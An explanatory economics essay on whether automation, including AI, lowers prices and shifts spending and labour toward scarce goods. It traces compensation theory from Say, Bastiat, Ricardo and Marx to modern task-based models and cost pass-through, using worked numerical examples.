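# Does automation lower prices and shift demand to scarce goods rather than displace labour?

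## The argument and the steps it depends on

Automation is the use of machines or software for tasks that employers used to pay people to do. Its first effect on workers is displacement, a fall in the demand for labour in those tasks. But employers mostly automate to cut costs, and lower costs can lead to lower prices. Buyers then have more money to spend on other things, and making those things takes labour. Many economists have held that this new demand for labour makes up for the displacement, so that automation moves work around without reducing it. This view is called compensation theory, and people have argued over it for more than two centuries.

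The same reasoning now runs through the debate about artificial intelligence. The economist Benjamin Jones (2026), in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, argues that workers should hope for AI that beats them by a wide margin at whatever it takes over. Its output would then become very cheap, and spending would move to the work that machines still do badly. His argument is a chain, and any link in it can fail while the others hold:

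1. Automation lowers the cost of making something.
2. The price falls too. *Pass-through* is the share of a change in cost that shows up in the price. A firm that holds its price up instead raises its *markup*, the price divided by the cost of producing one more unit.
3. Buyers have money left over, so their *real income* rises, meaning what their income can buy at current prices.
4. They spend the money. How much more of the cheaper product they buy depends on its *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage rise in quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. What else they buy depends on *income elasticities*, the percentage rise in the quantity bought of each good when income rises by one percent.
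5. The things they buy take people to make. Here *scarce goods* matter most: goods whose supply does not expand much when automation improves, so that they become dearer relative to everything else. A scarce good may need a great deal of labour, like nursing, or almost none, like a building plot.

### Where the money goes

Suppose a firm sells 1,000 units of a product a year at $10 each and spends the whole $10,000 on wages, its only cost. A machine then cuts the cost of a unit to $6, of which $4 is labour and $2 pays for the machine. Assume for now that sales stay at 1,000 units.

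| Who has the money | Before | After, if the price falls to $6 | After, if the price stays at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product's workers | $10,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Machine makers | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| The firm's owners | $0 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Buyers, to spend elsewhere | $0 | $4,000 | $0 |

The workers lose $6,000 and other people gain $6,000. The amounts would match with other numbers too, because the cost saving is the lost wages minus what the firm pays for the machine. So the money always becomes somebody's income. Whether it becomes wages depends on who gets it and what they buy.

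Let *a* be the share of the $4,000 that becomes wages once buyers or owners have spent it, counting wages all the way down the supply chain, and let *b* be the same share for the machine makers' $2,000. The change in total wages is then

−$6,000 + (*a* × $4,000) + (*b* × $2,000).

This is zero only if *a* = *b* = 1. Jones puts the *labour share*, the part of total income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, land or technology, at about two-thirds in the United States. If two-thirds of the redirected money also goes to workers, $4,000 comes back as wages and workers as a group are $2,000 worse off, so the labour share falls. The landlords and shareholders who receive the other $2,000 will spend it, but their spending only replaces what the poorer workers no longer spend. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, expect that automation will tend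 to reduce the labour share even when it raises the demand for labour.

Fewer dollars in wages need not make workers poorer, though. Take the two-thirds case again with the price at $6. If workers of all trades together buy 500 of the 1,000 units, they save $2,000 at the till, which cancels the lost wages. If they buy all 1,000 they come out $2,000 ahead. Now let the price stay at $10 while the owners spend their $4,000 on the same mix of things that buyers would have chosen. Total wages fall by the same $2,000, and workers get nothing back through prices. Pass-through can therefore decide what happens to *real wages*, pay measured by what it can buy, even when it makes no difference to the number of jobs. (An *automation supplier*, the firm that sells or rents out the technology, may also keep much of the saving for itself if it has no competitors, by charging far more than $2 for the machine.)

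These sums cover only total pay, so a $2,000 fall could mean fewer jobs or the same number at lower pay. They also assume that whoever gets the money spends it. The people who earn the new wages may not be the people who lost the old ones.

The example still shows that automation can both lower prices and displace labour. The price drops by 40 percent and the product's payroll by 60 percent, in the same year and because of the same machine. People disagree about the net result. According to *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on generative AI, it depends on how much more consumers buy, in that sector or in others, when prices fall, on how much of the work the technology automates, and on whether new tasks appear.

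### Say's water-carriers and Bastiat's franc

The argument that lower prices increase spending and create new jobs is older than the factory system. *A questão da maquinaria em Ricardo, Marx e Wicksell* (2021) reproduces a 1695 text that lists engines that cut tobacco and mills that saw boards, and argues that "Cheapness creates Expense, and gives fresh Employments".

The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say set out the argument in *A Treatise on Political Economy*, first published in 1803. When a hydraulic engine replaces a city's water-carriers, he wrote, local people together earn no less than before, but the money "takes a different direction". The carriers earn less, the mechanics and the capitalists who fund the engine earn more, and consumers also gain if water gets cheaper. Say acknowledged that this caused hardship, but he thought several things reduced the harm, including the slow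 spread of machines and the labour needed to build them. In the long run he expected more work than before, and his favourite example was printing. He estimated that one journeyman printer did the work of 200 copyists, leaving 199 of every 200 without a job, and guessed that making books had since come to employ a hundred times as many people as it did before the press.

Say's account depends heavily on one assumption and on his choice of examples. He assumed that competition passes the full saving on to buyers, because no inventor can keep a secret for long. His main examples, books and cotton, are products whose sales grew enormously when they became cheap.

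Frédéric Bastiat, in *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen* (1850), saw that the second point does not generalise. If every man in a country already wears a hat, halving the price of hats will not double the number sold. Bastiat thought this didn't matter, since the buyers would spend the difference on something else. In his example, James Goodfellow pays two workers a franc each, rigs up ropes and weights that halve the labour, and dismisses one of them. Everyone sees the dismissed worker but not the franc Goodfellow has saved, which he will use to hire that worker for a new job. Competition later forces Goodfellow to cut his price by a franc, and his customers then have the franc and do the hiring. Bastiat concluded that "never, never are economies effected at the expense of jobs and wages."

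It has no exceptions because, in his example, the ropes and weights cost nothing, so no money goes to a machine maker and the whole spare franc goes to a worker. In the terms used above, he assumed that *a* equals 1. If Goodfellow spends his franc renting a better plot of land, the second worker stays idle.

### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, the most influential English economist of his time, at first agreed with Say. He told Parliament in 1819 that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labour". His *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* describes this old opinion at some length, including every step of the argument. Competition brings the price down to the cost of production, so the same money wages buy more. Suppose machinery quadruples the stockings that a given number of workers can make, while demand for stockings only doubles. Some stocking-makers lose their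 jobs, but the capital that employed them still exists, and its owners will use it to make something else. People will buy that too, because their desire for conveniences and ornaments has no limit. In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition and withdrew the part of the argument that concerned workers.

Ricardo reasoned from a numerical example. A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes to pay workers. In a normal year the workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves £2,000 of profit. One year he sets half of them to build a machine. They produce a machine worth £7,500 and the rest produce necessaries worth £7,500, so the total is still £15,000. But after taking his usual £2,000 from the necessaries, he has only £5,500 left to pay workers. From then on, a much smaller workforce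 uses the machine to produce £7,500 a year, which replaces the £5,500 and leaves the same £2,000 of profit. The capitalist's profit is unchanged, but his demand for labour has fallen by more than half. Ricardo called a country's profit and rent its net produce, and the total including wages its gross produce. He wrote that he had been mistaken to suppose that gross produce must rise whenever net produce does.

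This is a stronger claim than that displaced workers suffer, because it includes a fall in total output. Economists have disputed it ever since. *Ricardo versus Wicksell on Job Losses and Technological Change* (Humphrey 2004) recounts how, a century later, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell reworked the model and concluded instead that technical progress raises total output and preserves jobs. *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* (Samuelson 1988) then identified an error in Wicksell's analysis and showed that Ricardo's result follows, provided that the supply of labour adjusts to keep wages at subsistence. Under that assumption, a fall in the demand for labour eventually reduces the population, and output shrinks with it. The assumption describes a rich modern economy poorly, so the prediction of falling output probably doesn't carry over. The point about motives still applies,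 since owners install machines to make a profit, and a machine can be profitable whether or not anyone hires the workers it replaces.

Ricardo still supported machinery. He said he had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but that real inventions arrive gradually and are mostly funded from new savings rather than money already paying wages. He also expected cheaper goods to make saving easier, and the extra savings to be used to hire people again. A country that discouraged machines, he thought, would only drive its capital abroad. Another of his observations bears directly on the fifth link. A landlord who spends his income on servants employs more people than one who spends it on carriages and furniture, so workers have a stake in what the rich choose to buy.

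Nobody knows exactly what changed Ricardo's mind. Piero Sraffa's *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy* quotes a diarist who believed that his own objection, raised over dinner at Ricardo's house, had started the change. Acemoglu and Johnson think Ricardo was more likely influenced by what happened to the handloom weavers. Machine-spun yarn had first made weaving a well-paid trade, but a weaver's weekly wage then fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820. They link this fall to the power loom, though their own figures suggest that it was only part of the cause. In 1820 Britain had about 14,000 power looms and some 240,000 handloom weavers, and piece rates had been falling since 1800. The many people who took up weaving when it paid well probably also pushed wages down.

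### Marx and the modern version

In *The Theory of Compensation as Regards the Workpeople Displaced by Machinery*, a section of the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Marx disputes the claim that a machine frees enough capital to re-employ the workers it displaces. In his example, a carpet manufacturer pays 100 men £30 a year each, then dismisses 50 of them and spends their £1,500 on machinery. This leaves no capital to hire anyone. If the machinery costs only £1,000, the remaining £500 would employ about 16 of the 50, and fewer once some of it is spent on materials. Making the machinery employs mechanics, but their wages are only part of its price. It also lasts for years, so they have steady work only as long as one manufacturer after another keeps replacing workers with machines. The dismissed men also become "non-buyers", which hurts the trades that used to feed and clothe them.

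The first version of Marx's carpet factory example proves less than it seems to, because the machine costs as much as the wages it replaces, which leaves no saving to pass on. When the dismissed men stop buying, total demand falls only if whoever now has the money doesn't spend it. Marx allows for such spending with a proviso about an increase "from some other quarter". But he was right that nothing in the mechanism ensures that as many jobs are created as were lost.

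Marx also conceded that machinery may raise employment in other industries, since making more cloth takes more cotton and coal, and richer owners want luxuries and servants. In the 1861 census of England and Wales he found 1,208,648 servants, about 200 more than all the workers in textile factories and mines combined. Five new industries, including railways and telegraphy, employed 94,145 people. Some of the new wealth had evidently gone to domestic service, which takes a lot of labour. Marx regarded such work as a modern form of slavery and drew no comfort from it.

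Economists still use this framework. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz (2025), in *New Technologies and Employment*, review the channels of compensation, three of which match rows in the table above. The machine makers' $2,000 is compensation through new machinery, which does nothing for employment when the new machine only replaces a worn-out one. The buyers' $4,000 is compensation through lower prices, which requires real competition and people who don't put off spending. If the owners keep the $4,000, compensation has to come through new investment, which firms may delay or put into yet more equipment. A fourth channel is falling wages, which encourage employers to hire but reduce what workers can spend. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz are most confident about new products, which create new markets but also displace some older goods. Vivarelli's earlier survey, *Innovation and Employment* (2007), seems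 about right in concluding that compensation is always at work but that nobody can assume beforehand that it will be complete.

### The lump of labour

In popular debate about AI, people often skip all this and accuse those worried about jobs of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does leaves less for people. The phrase probably goes back to David Schloss, who, according to Angry Bear's *LOMPIGHEID*, applied it in 1891 to workers who thought that a man who produced as much as he could was taking jobs from the unemployed. In May 2026 the venture capital firm a16z published *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, an essay that describes fears of a permanent underclass as the old fallacy "with updated branding". The St. Louis Fed's *Examining the "Lump of Labor" Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020)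 makes the textbook case that other industries are guaranteed to grow when one declines, because human wants are infinite.

The charge is fair against anyone who concludes that there is less work in total just because a machine now does a particular task. The economist Richard Layard, quoted in Angry Bear's *If There Is Any Such Thing* (2017), identified the error as taking output as given. In the running example, someone who counts only the $6,000 of lost wages makes this error.

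But Layard also wrote that one must always have a theory of how output is determined, and this applies to optimists too. If wants are infinite, buyers will find a use for their $4,000, but *a* need not be anywhere near 1, because people can also want land, electricity and machine-made goods without limit. Infinite wants also don't determine how soon the new jobs come. A Reuters column, *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world*, agrees that it is a fallacy to assume a fixed quantity of work, but still warns that fiscal and monetary policy may react too slowly to short-term disruption. The accusation also doesn't apply to the classical critics. Ricardo did not assume a fixed quantity of work; he derived a fall in output from his premises. In Marx's own illustration of cloth-making, output quadruples.

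The gap is clearest in the limiting case. Jones, though optimistic, grants that if machines came to do everything better than people, goods would be very cheap and nearly all income would go to the machines' owners. People would still want as much as ever. Ricardo reached a similar conclusion in a June 1821 letter, quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson, where he wrote that if machinery could do all the work that labour does, "there would be no demand for labor."

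## How large the cost saving is

Firms rarely install a machine that costs more than the labour it replaces, so the first step in the argument, that automation lowers costs, usually holds. But the saving can be tiny. In the earlier example, a machine takes over $6 of the labour in each of 1,000 units of a $10 product. Suppose that competition makes the firm pass the whole saving on to buyers, sales don't change, and only the cost of the machine varies.

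| Machine cost per unit | Wages lost | Machine makers receive | Buyers save | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.40 | $6,000 | $5,400 | $600 | $9.40 |
| $2.00 | $6,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $6.00 |
| $0.06 | $6,000 | $60 | $5,940 | $4.06 |

All three machines are worth installing and displace the same people, but the price falls by 6 percent with the most expensive machine and by 59 percent with the cheapest. If two-thirds of the redirected money again becomes wages, total pay falls by $2,000 with each machine. If workers buy half of the units, they break even with the $2 machine, as before. Lower prices save them $300 with the most expensive machine and $2,970 with the cheapest, so the same job losses can leave workers as a group $1,700 worse off or $970 better off, depending on how much the machine cuts costs.

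### Beating workers by a mile

Benjamin Jones, in his essay for AI Frontiers, hopes that any AI that takes over a task "beats us by a mile". His main precedent is farming. In the eighteenth century 80 to 90 percent of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2 percent do. By 2001 a combine harvester could process a million pounds of corn in eight hours. Real income per worker is about 25 times what it was in the late eighteenth century, and the companies that make the harvesters account for a tiny part of the economy. If farm machines had been only slightly better than farmhands, Jones argues, people would have lost their jobs without getting much cheaper food, and the machines would have accounted for a larger share of national income.

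That last effect can make the weak machine worse than the table shows. Suppose that two-thirds of what buyers save becomes wages, but only a third of what machine makers receive does, because more of it goes to the owners of factories and patents. Total pay then falls by $3,800 with the $5.40 machine and by $2,020 with the six-cent one.

Jones's other precedent is computing. A person needs about a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers. Jones reckons that his smartphone can do 500 billion such multiplications in that minute, at about one five-thousandth of the cost of the person's time. Computers now do an enormous amount of work, yet American business investment in computer equipment and software peaks at around 4 percent of GDP, and households spend several times as much on restaurant meals as on computers.

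He expects AI to follow the same pattern, since computers are fast and electricity costs less than wages. That seems right for work that AI can do unaided. But the smartphone comparison counts only the cost of electricity, not the price of the phone. A firm that automates with AI must also pay for chips and data centres, the supplier's margin, and often the wages of people who check the output. Where checking takes most of the time that the work used to take, even free AI would bring only a modest saving.

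### Corn and corn chips

Jones puts the farm price of corn at about 10 cents a pound, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs $4. The other $3.90 pays for transport, storage, processing, packaging and retailing. If corn became free, the bag would get at most 2.5 percent cheaper.

If the recipe doesn't change, automating a task can't lower a product's price by more than the task's share of the total cost. In the table above, the limit is 60 percent, and the six-cent machine nearly reaches it. Each improvement also saves less than the one before. Halving the cost of corn takes 5 cents off the bag, and halving it again takes off 2.5. Early farm machines could save much more, because farm labour made up so much of the cost of living when most people farmed.

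Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, makes the same point about computers. In a remark quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he observes that a desktop has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but that its user is not 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for the limit. Let *s* be the share of total costs that goes on some set of tasks, and suppose that machines become infinitely good at them. Output then grows by a factor of

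(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*)).

The *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, measures how readily producers replace one task with another when relative costs change. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, so extra output of one task is a poor replacement for output of another. They call the tasks weak links because total output depends most on whichever task is scarcest. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1 percent, or by about 2 percent if *σ* were 0.5. If all human cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by about 18 percent, or by 50 percent with the higher *σ*.

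These figures are low partly because the formula holds the output of every other task fixed, so the people whose work AI takes over add nothing elsewhere. Compensation theory predicts that they will move to the remaining tasks, and if they do, the gain is considerably larger.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises other objections to the model behind the formula. In the model, a single stock of ideas makes machines better at every task, but firms have strong incentives to aim research at the bottlenecks. Coey also points out that AI in software engineering is becoming something like a digital worker, and that investment could increase the number of such workers much faster than the human workforce grows. Finally, the model has either a machine or a person do each task, but people often work on a task with AI, which could make them more productive at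 the tasks that limit output. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions to the model is much easier than building them.

The first objection seems the most important for prices. The 2.5 percent limit holds for one improvement in one task. It is a poor guide to the effect of a technology that spreads from growing corn to trucking it and stocking it in supermarkets. In their own history, described below, Jones and Tonetti attribute most past growth to machines taking on more tasks.

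### Displacement against productivity

The running example covers a single product, while *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017) models a whole economy in which people and machines divide up a list of tasks. Machines can do only some of the tasks, and for those, firms use either people or machines, whichever is cheaper. When a new technology lets machines do more of the tasks, it has two effects on wages. The *displacement effect* lowers wages because workers crowd into the remaining tasks. The *productivity effect* raises wages because cheaper production increases output, which increases demand for the other inputs, including labour.

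The simplest case shows how large the saving has to be. Suppose that every task has equal weight, so that each receives the same share of total spending whatever it costs. Machines do a share *I* of the tasks and people do the rest. All workers are alike and can do any task, everyone has a job, and the amounts of capital and labour are fixed. Workers then receive a share 1 − *I* of total income, and the wage is that share of output divided by the number of workers. Now let machines take over slightly more. For each unit of *I*, the change in the logarithm of the wage is

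ln(*w*/*r*) − 1/(1 − *I*),

where *w* is the cost of having people do the newly automated task and *r* is the cost of having a machine do it. Moving one percentage point of all tasks changes the wage by about this many percent.

The first term is the growth in output. If machines do a task at half the cost of workers, moving 1 percent of all tasks to them raises total output by about 0.7 percent, since ln 2 is about 0.7. The second term is displacement. If people do half of all tasks and lose one percentage point of them, they lose 2 percent of their tasks, and their share of income falls by the same 2 percent. Wages therefore fall by about 1.3 percent. For wages to rise, ln(*w*/*r*) has to exceed 2, so the worker must cost more than about 7.4 times as much as the machine.

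| Worker's cost ÷ machine's cost | Output, capital fixed | Wage, capital fixed | Wage after capital adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | +0.1% | −1.9% | +0.2% |
| 2 | +0.7% | −1.3% | +1.4% |
| 7.4 | +2.0% | 0 | +4.0% |
| 20 | +3.0% | +1.0% | +6.0% |

(Each row moves one percentage point of tasks, starting from *I* = 0.5.)

Economists call the machines in the top rows *so-so automation*. They are good enough to take over people's work but too expensive to make the economy much richer. Even impressive technology can be so-so automation. In this example, a machine that halves the cost of a task still lowers wages.

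The threshold also rises as automation spreads. It is about 3.5 when machines do a fifth of all tasks and about 148 when they do four-fifths, because each further task automated is then a larger share of the tasks people still do. In this simple case *I*, the share of tasks that machines do, is also capital's share of income. That share was 42 percent in American private business in 2023, according to figures Jones and Tonetti use, which would put the threshold at about 5.6. This isn't an estimate for the real economy, where tasks differ in weight and workers can't all do each other's jobs, but it gives some idea of how far Jones's "mile" might be.

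### When capital can grow

The last column of the table looks much better for workers, and the reason is that people can build more machines. Automation increases the demand for capital. In the short run this makes capital dearer, which eats into the saving. The higher return then encourages investment, and in the long run Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that the price of capital goes back to where it started. Competition leaves firms no extra profit, and the owners of capital earn the same return per machine as before. The whole saving therefore has to go to workers. In the equal-weight case the wage formula becomes

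ln(*w*/*r*) / (1 − *I*),

which is positive whenever the machine is cheaper at all. Even the machine with a 10 percent cost advantage eventually raises wages by 0.2 percent.

The two columns show opposite results for the same machine, and much of the disagreement over so-so automation is over which column applies. The long-run result requires a large increase in capital. If a machine costs half as much as the worker it replaces, automating one percentage point of tasks requires the capital stock to grow by about 5.4 percent. Wages are lower until people have saved and invested that much. Accumulating capital can also hurt workers for a while, because cheaper capital makes more tasks worth automating, and automating a task that is barely worth it displaces workers with almost no cost saving.

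Acemoglu and Restrepo divide workers into low-skill and high-skill groups, and allow machines to take over tasks from either. In the long run, total wages rise and automation can't lower the pay of both groups, but it can still lower the pay of the group whose tasks the machines took. In the short run, both groups can lose because of what they call ripple effects. For example, if software takes over some of accountants' work, the accountants may compete for less skilled office jobs and push down wages there too.

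### Savings that come after the switch

Jones and Tonetti argue that firms usually save nothing when they first replace a worker with a machine, because machines improve gradually and a firm switches as soon as the machine's cost falls to the worker's. In the running example, the firm would install the machine when it cost $6 a unit. The price would stay at $10, but the workers would still lose their $6,000.

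The gain comes after a task is automated, because machines keep improving quickly. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950 machines in American private business have improved at their tasks by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people have at theirs. The gap was at least 3 points in every sector they studied, and 9.5 points in computer and electronics manufacturing. They suspect that a graduate today without a computer is not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate was in 1950.

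They also calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the old ones, private business would have lost 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity, the growth in output that more labour and capital do not explain. As in the corn example, improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon brings little further gain, because those tasks become a negligible part of total costs. Farming alone would have lost only 28 percent. If firms had stopped in 1987, car manufacturing would have lost 57 percent of its later productivity growth, and retail 50 percent.

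These estimates are shaky. To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each sector and judge, decade by decade, which ones machines did. If the true rate of automation were half of what ChatGPT reported, the gap of 3.6 points would shrink to 0.1. The results also depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.5, which gave a gap of 6.2 points and a loss of 134 percent, meaning that productivity would have fallen. In the March version, an elasticity of 0.1 gives a gap of 2.2 points and a loss of 57 percent. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave in February, put automation's part in past growth at "around half". The direction of the result stays the same under most of these changes, but its size is very uncertain.

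If machines and workers do cost the same when a task is first automated, displacement comes first and the saving follows over many years. Combining the two models gives a rough estimate of the delay. In the equal-weight case with machines doing half of all tasks, a newly automated task starts to raise wages once the machine is 7.4 times cheaper than workers. Starting from equal cost, that takes about 55 years if the machine's cost advantage grows by 3.6 percent a year, or about 21 years at the computer industry's pace. Both estimates hold capital fixed, so they overstate the delay, perhaps by a lot. They still suggest that a generation of workers could lose from a machine before it makes everyone richer.

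AI may not fit this gradual pattern. Jones and Tonetti's result requires costs to change smoothly, and they note that if costs change abruptly, productivity jumps when firms switch to machines. If no machine could do a task at any price last year and a new model does it this year for a few cents, there is never a point at which the machine and the worker cost the same, so the saving comes at the same time as the displacement. Benjamin Jones hopes for this case, which lowers prices more but gives workers less warning.

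### Better machines and the labour share

Once a machine has taken over a task, further improvements to the machine displace nobody from that task. A 2024 growth model by Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu, which Jones and Tonetti build on, separates these improvements from automation itself. In their model, automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, while making machines better at tasks they already do lowers it.

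The running example shows both effects. At first, wages make up the product's whole cost. When the firm installs a $6 machine, wages drop to $4 out of $10, or 40 percent. As the machine gets cheaper, the $4 becomes a larger share of a smaller total, reaching 67 percent when the machine costs $2 and almost 99 percent when it costs six cents. The workers on this product still earn $4,000 in total, so they have not regained any lost earnings, but buyers spend less on machines and have more left for other things. In the Jones and Liu model, the two effects can balance, so that firms keep automating forever while labour's share of income stays the same. That would explain how the United States could automate most farm work without labour's share of income collapsing.

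The result requires an elasticity of substitution below 1. If it is exactly 1, as in the equal-weight case, firms use proportionally more machines as machines get cheaper, so the shares don't change. If it is above 1, spending on machines rises as they get cheaper, and better machines lower the labour share.

Past evidence suggests that the elasticity between tasks is below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3 on average, and more recent estimates of between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks. Computers fit the pattern. Their share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although a chip now holds some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. It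 is less certain that AI will fit the pattern. A computer that multiplies faster does not help with plumbing, but a system that can learn many kinds of work may replace one input with another much more easily than earlier machines did.

A high labour share can also go with low pay. Jones and Tonetti's estimates imply that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, nearly all income in private business would now go to workers, but productivity would have risen by only about 12 percent by 2023, whereas it actually more than doubled.

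Capital's share of income in American private business averaged 35 percent between 1950 and 2023 but was 42 percent in 2023. New automation may therefore have outpaced the improvement of old machines rather than balancing it. But Jones and Tonetti assume perfect competition, so their capital share also includes any profit that firms make by charging more than their costs.

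## How much of the saving reaches buyers

In the running example, a machine cuts the cost of a $10 product to $6. A firm that still charges $10 makes $4 on each unit, so a rival with the same machine can charge $9 and take its customers. The first firm then has to go lower, and the undercutting stops only when the price reaches $6. Say relied on this competition to pass the whole saving to buyers.

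Buyers get the saving only if rival firms can get the machine too. Suppose some can't, and the firms with machines can make only 600 of the 1,000 units people buy a year at $10. The other 400 still cost $10 each to make, and nobody will make them for less, so every unit sells for $10. The automated firms keep the whole saving of $2,400 a year. The price drops only once firms with machines can supply the whole market. According to RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, a change in one firm's costs doesn't move the price at all if the firm is one of very many.

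So buyers may have to wait for lower prices, as they did in Bastiat's story, where Goodfellow kept the franc he saved until others copied him. Patents, trade secrets and the cost of equipment can make the wait longer.

### When every firm can automate

Even when every firm has the machine and none has market power, buyers may not get the whole saving. The formula for their share comes from tax theory, because a machine that cuts the cost of each unit by $4 affects the price the same way as abolishing a $4 tax on each unit.

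Suppose that the cost of a unit falls by $1 and the price falls by *ρ* dollars, so that *ρ* is the pass-through. Buyers want more units because the price is lower by *ρ*. Firms offer more units because they keep 1 − *ρ* dollars more on each one. The price settles where the two increases match, which gives

*ρ* = 1 / (1 + *ε*D / *ε*S).

Here *ε*D is the price elasticity of demand and *ε*S is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the quantity firms offer rises when the price rises by one percent. Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, trace the result to the engineer Fleeming Jenkin in the early 1870s.

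Buyers get more of the saving when firms can easily expand. If firms can produce any amount at the same unit cost, the elasticity of supply is infinite and buyers get the whole saving. If the elasticities of supply and demand are both 1, buyers get half. Raising the supply elasticity to 4 while demand stays at 1 increases their share to 80 percent. The rest doesn't reach buyers because the lower price attracts more of them. Serving them takes overtime, poorer land or older equipment, which pushes the unit cost part of the way back up.

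If output can't grow at all, buyers get none of the saving. For example, if a machine starts picking grapes in a famous wine region with no more land to plant, the same number of bottles goes to the same drinkers at the same price, and the vineyard owners keep the saving. Competition between winemakers doesn't help buyers, because the winemakers compete for the land.

### What a monopolist passes on

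Even a monopolist usually lowers its price when its costs fall. Each extra sale then brings in more profit, so it is worth cutting the price to sell more. The size of the cut depends on the shape of the demand curve.

Suppose that a monopolist faces straight-line demand, selling 1,000 units at $10 and losing 100 sales for each extra dollar on the price, so that nobody buys at $20. If a unit costs *c*, the profit at price *p* is (*p* − *c*) × 100 × (20 − *p*). Profit is highest when *p* = (20 + *c*)/2, halfway between the cost and the price at which sales reach zero, so the price falls by half of any fall in cost.

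Suppose instead that demand has the same elasticity, *e*, at every price. The elasticity has to be above 1, or the monopolist could always make more by charging more. The most profitable price is then *c* × *e*/(*e* − 1), so pass-through is *e*/(*e* − 1), which is always more than 100 percent. In an example from RBB Economics, the elasticity is 2 and the monopolist charges twice its cost, so a one-dollar fall in cost lowers the price by two dollars.

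| Seller | Price if a unit costs $10 | Price if a unit costs $6 | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing firms, constant unit cost | $10.00 | $6.00 | 100% |
| Monopolist, straight-line demand | $15.00 | $13.00 | 50% |
| Monopolist, constant elasticity of 2 | $20.00 | $12.00 | 200% |
| Monopolist, constant elasticity of 5 | $12.50 | $7.50 | 125% |

The price falls in every row, but the monopolists charge well above cost both before and after getting the machine. High pass-through doesn't mean a low price, because the monopolist in the third row passes on double the saving and still charges more than competing firms did before they had the machine.

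With straight-line demand, a monopolist passes on half of a fall in cost, but buyers get only a third of the total gain. Weyl and Fabinger's analysis implies that, for a small fall in cost, buyers gain *ρ* dollars for every dollar the monopolist gains. The monopolist could leave its price alone and keep the whole saving, so it cuts the price only when that is at least as profitable. In the second row of the table, the monopolist's sales rise from 500 to 700 units and its profit from $2,500 to $4,900. Buyers gain $1,000 on the units they were already buying and $200 on the extra ones, or $1,200 in total. If competing firms had sold the product, the same machine would have made buyers $4,800 better off.

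Partial pass-through also affects workers. In the earlier case where workers buy half of the units and break even at a price of $6, they are $1,000 worse off if the price falls only to $8.

A monopolist that keeps its price unchanged is therefore unusual. An unchanged price is more likely when only one firm has the machine but its rivals can still make the product for $10. With the straight-line demand above, the firm would like to charge $13, but it would lose every customer if it charged more than $10. It charges slightly less than $10, takes the whole market and passes on almost none of the saving. It would go lower only if demand were more sensitive to price. For example, if sales fell to zero at $12 instead of $20, its best price would be $9.

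### Between competition and monopoly

Most markets have a few firms, or many firms selling slightly different products. In a standard model, *n* identical firms each decide how much to produce. If demand is a straight line and unit costs are constant, the firms pass on *n*/(*n* + 1) of a cost cut to buyers, which is half with one firm, two-thirds with two and 91 percent with ten.

Ritz (2019), in *Does competition increase pass-through?*, shows that the link between more competition and more pass-through depends on constant unit costs. If the cost of an additional unit rises quickly with output, a competitive market can pass on less than a monopoly does, because it produces more to begin with. In one of his examples, with straight-line demand and a demand elasticity of 2, this happens once one percent more output raises the cost of an additional unit by more than one percent. With constant-elasticity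 demand, competition lowers pass-through even when unit costs are constant, from above 100 percent under monopoly towards 100 percent as firms enter. More competition still lowers the price in Ritz's model, even when it reduces pass-through.

Many products also go through several firms before they reach a buyer, and their pass-through rates multiply together. If a food processor and a supermarket each pass on half of a cost cut, the shopper gets a quarter of it.

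*The Simple Economics of Asymmetric Cost Pass-Through* (Ritz, 2015) shows that prices can rise quickly when costs go up and fall slowly when costs go down even under perfect competition, although people often blame this pattern on a lack of competition. The studies that RBB Economics reviewed suggest that the difference fades over time. Shops' preference for prices ending in 9 probably doesn't matter much either. A shop may ignore several small cost cuts and then take a whole dollar off, but *Focal Pricing Constraints and Pass-Through of Input Cost Changes* (Arduini, 2026) proves that such habits leave pass-through unchanged on average.

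### Who gained from earlier innovations

The best-known estimate of who gets the gains from new technology comes from the Yale economist William Nordhaus, who calculated that innovators keep only about 2.2 percent of the total value their innovations create. ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, cites this figure in *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation* (2026) as evidence that consumers benefit most.

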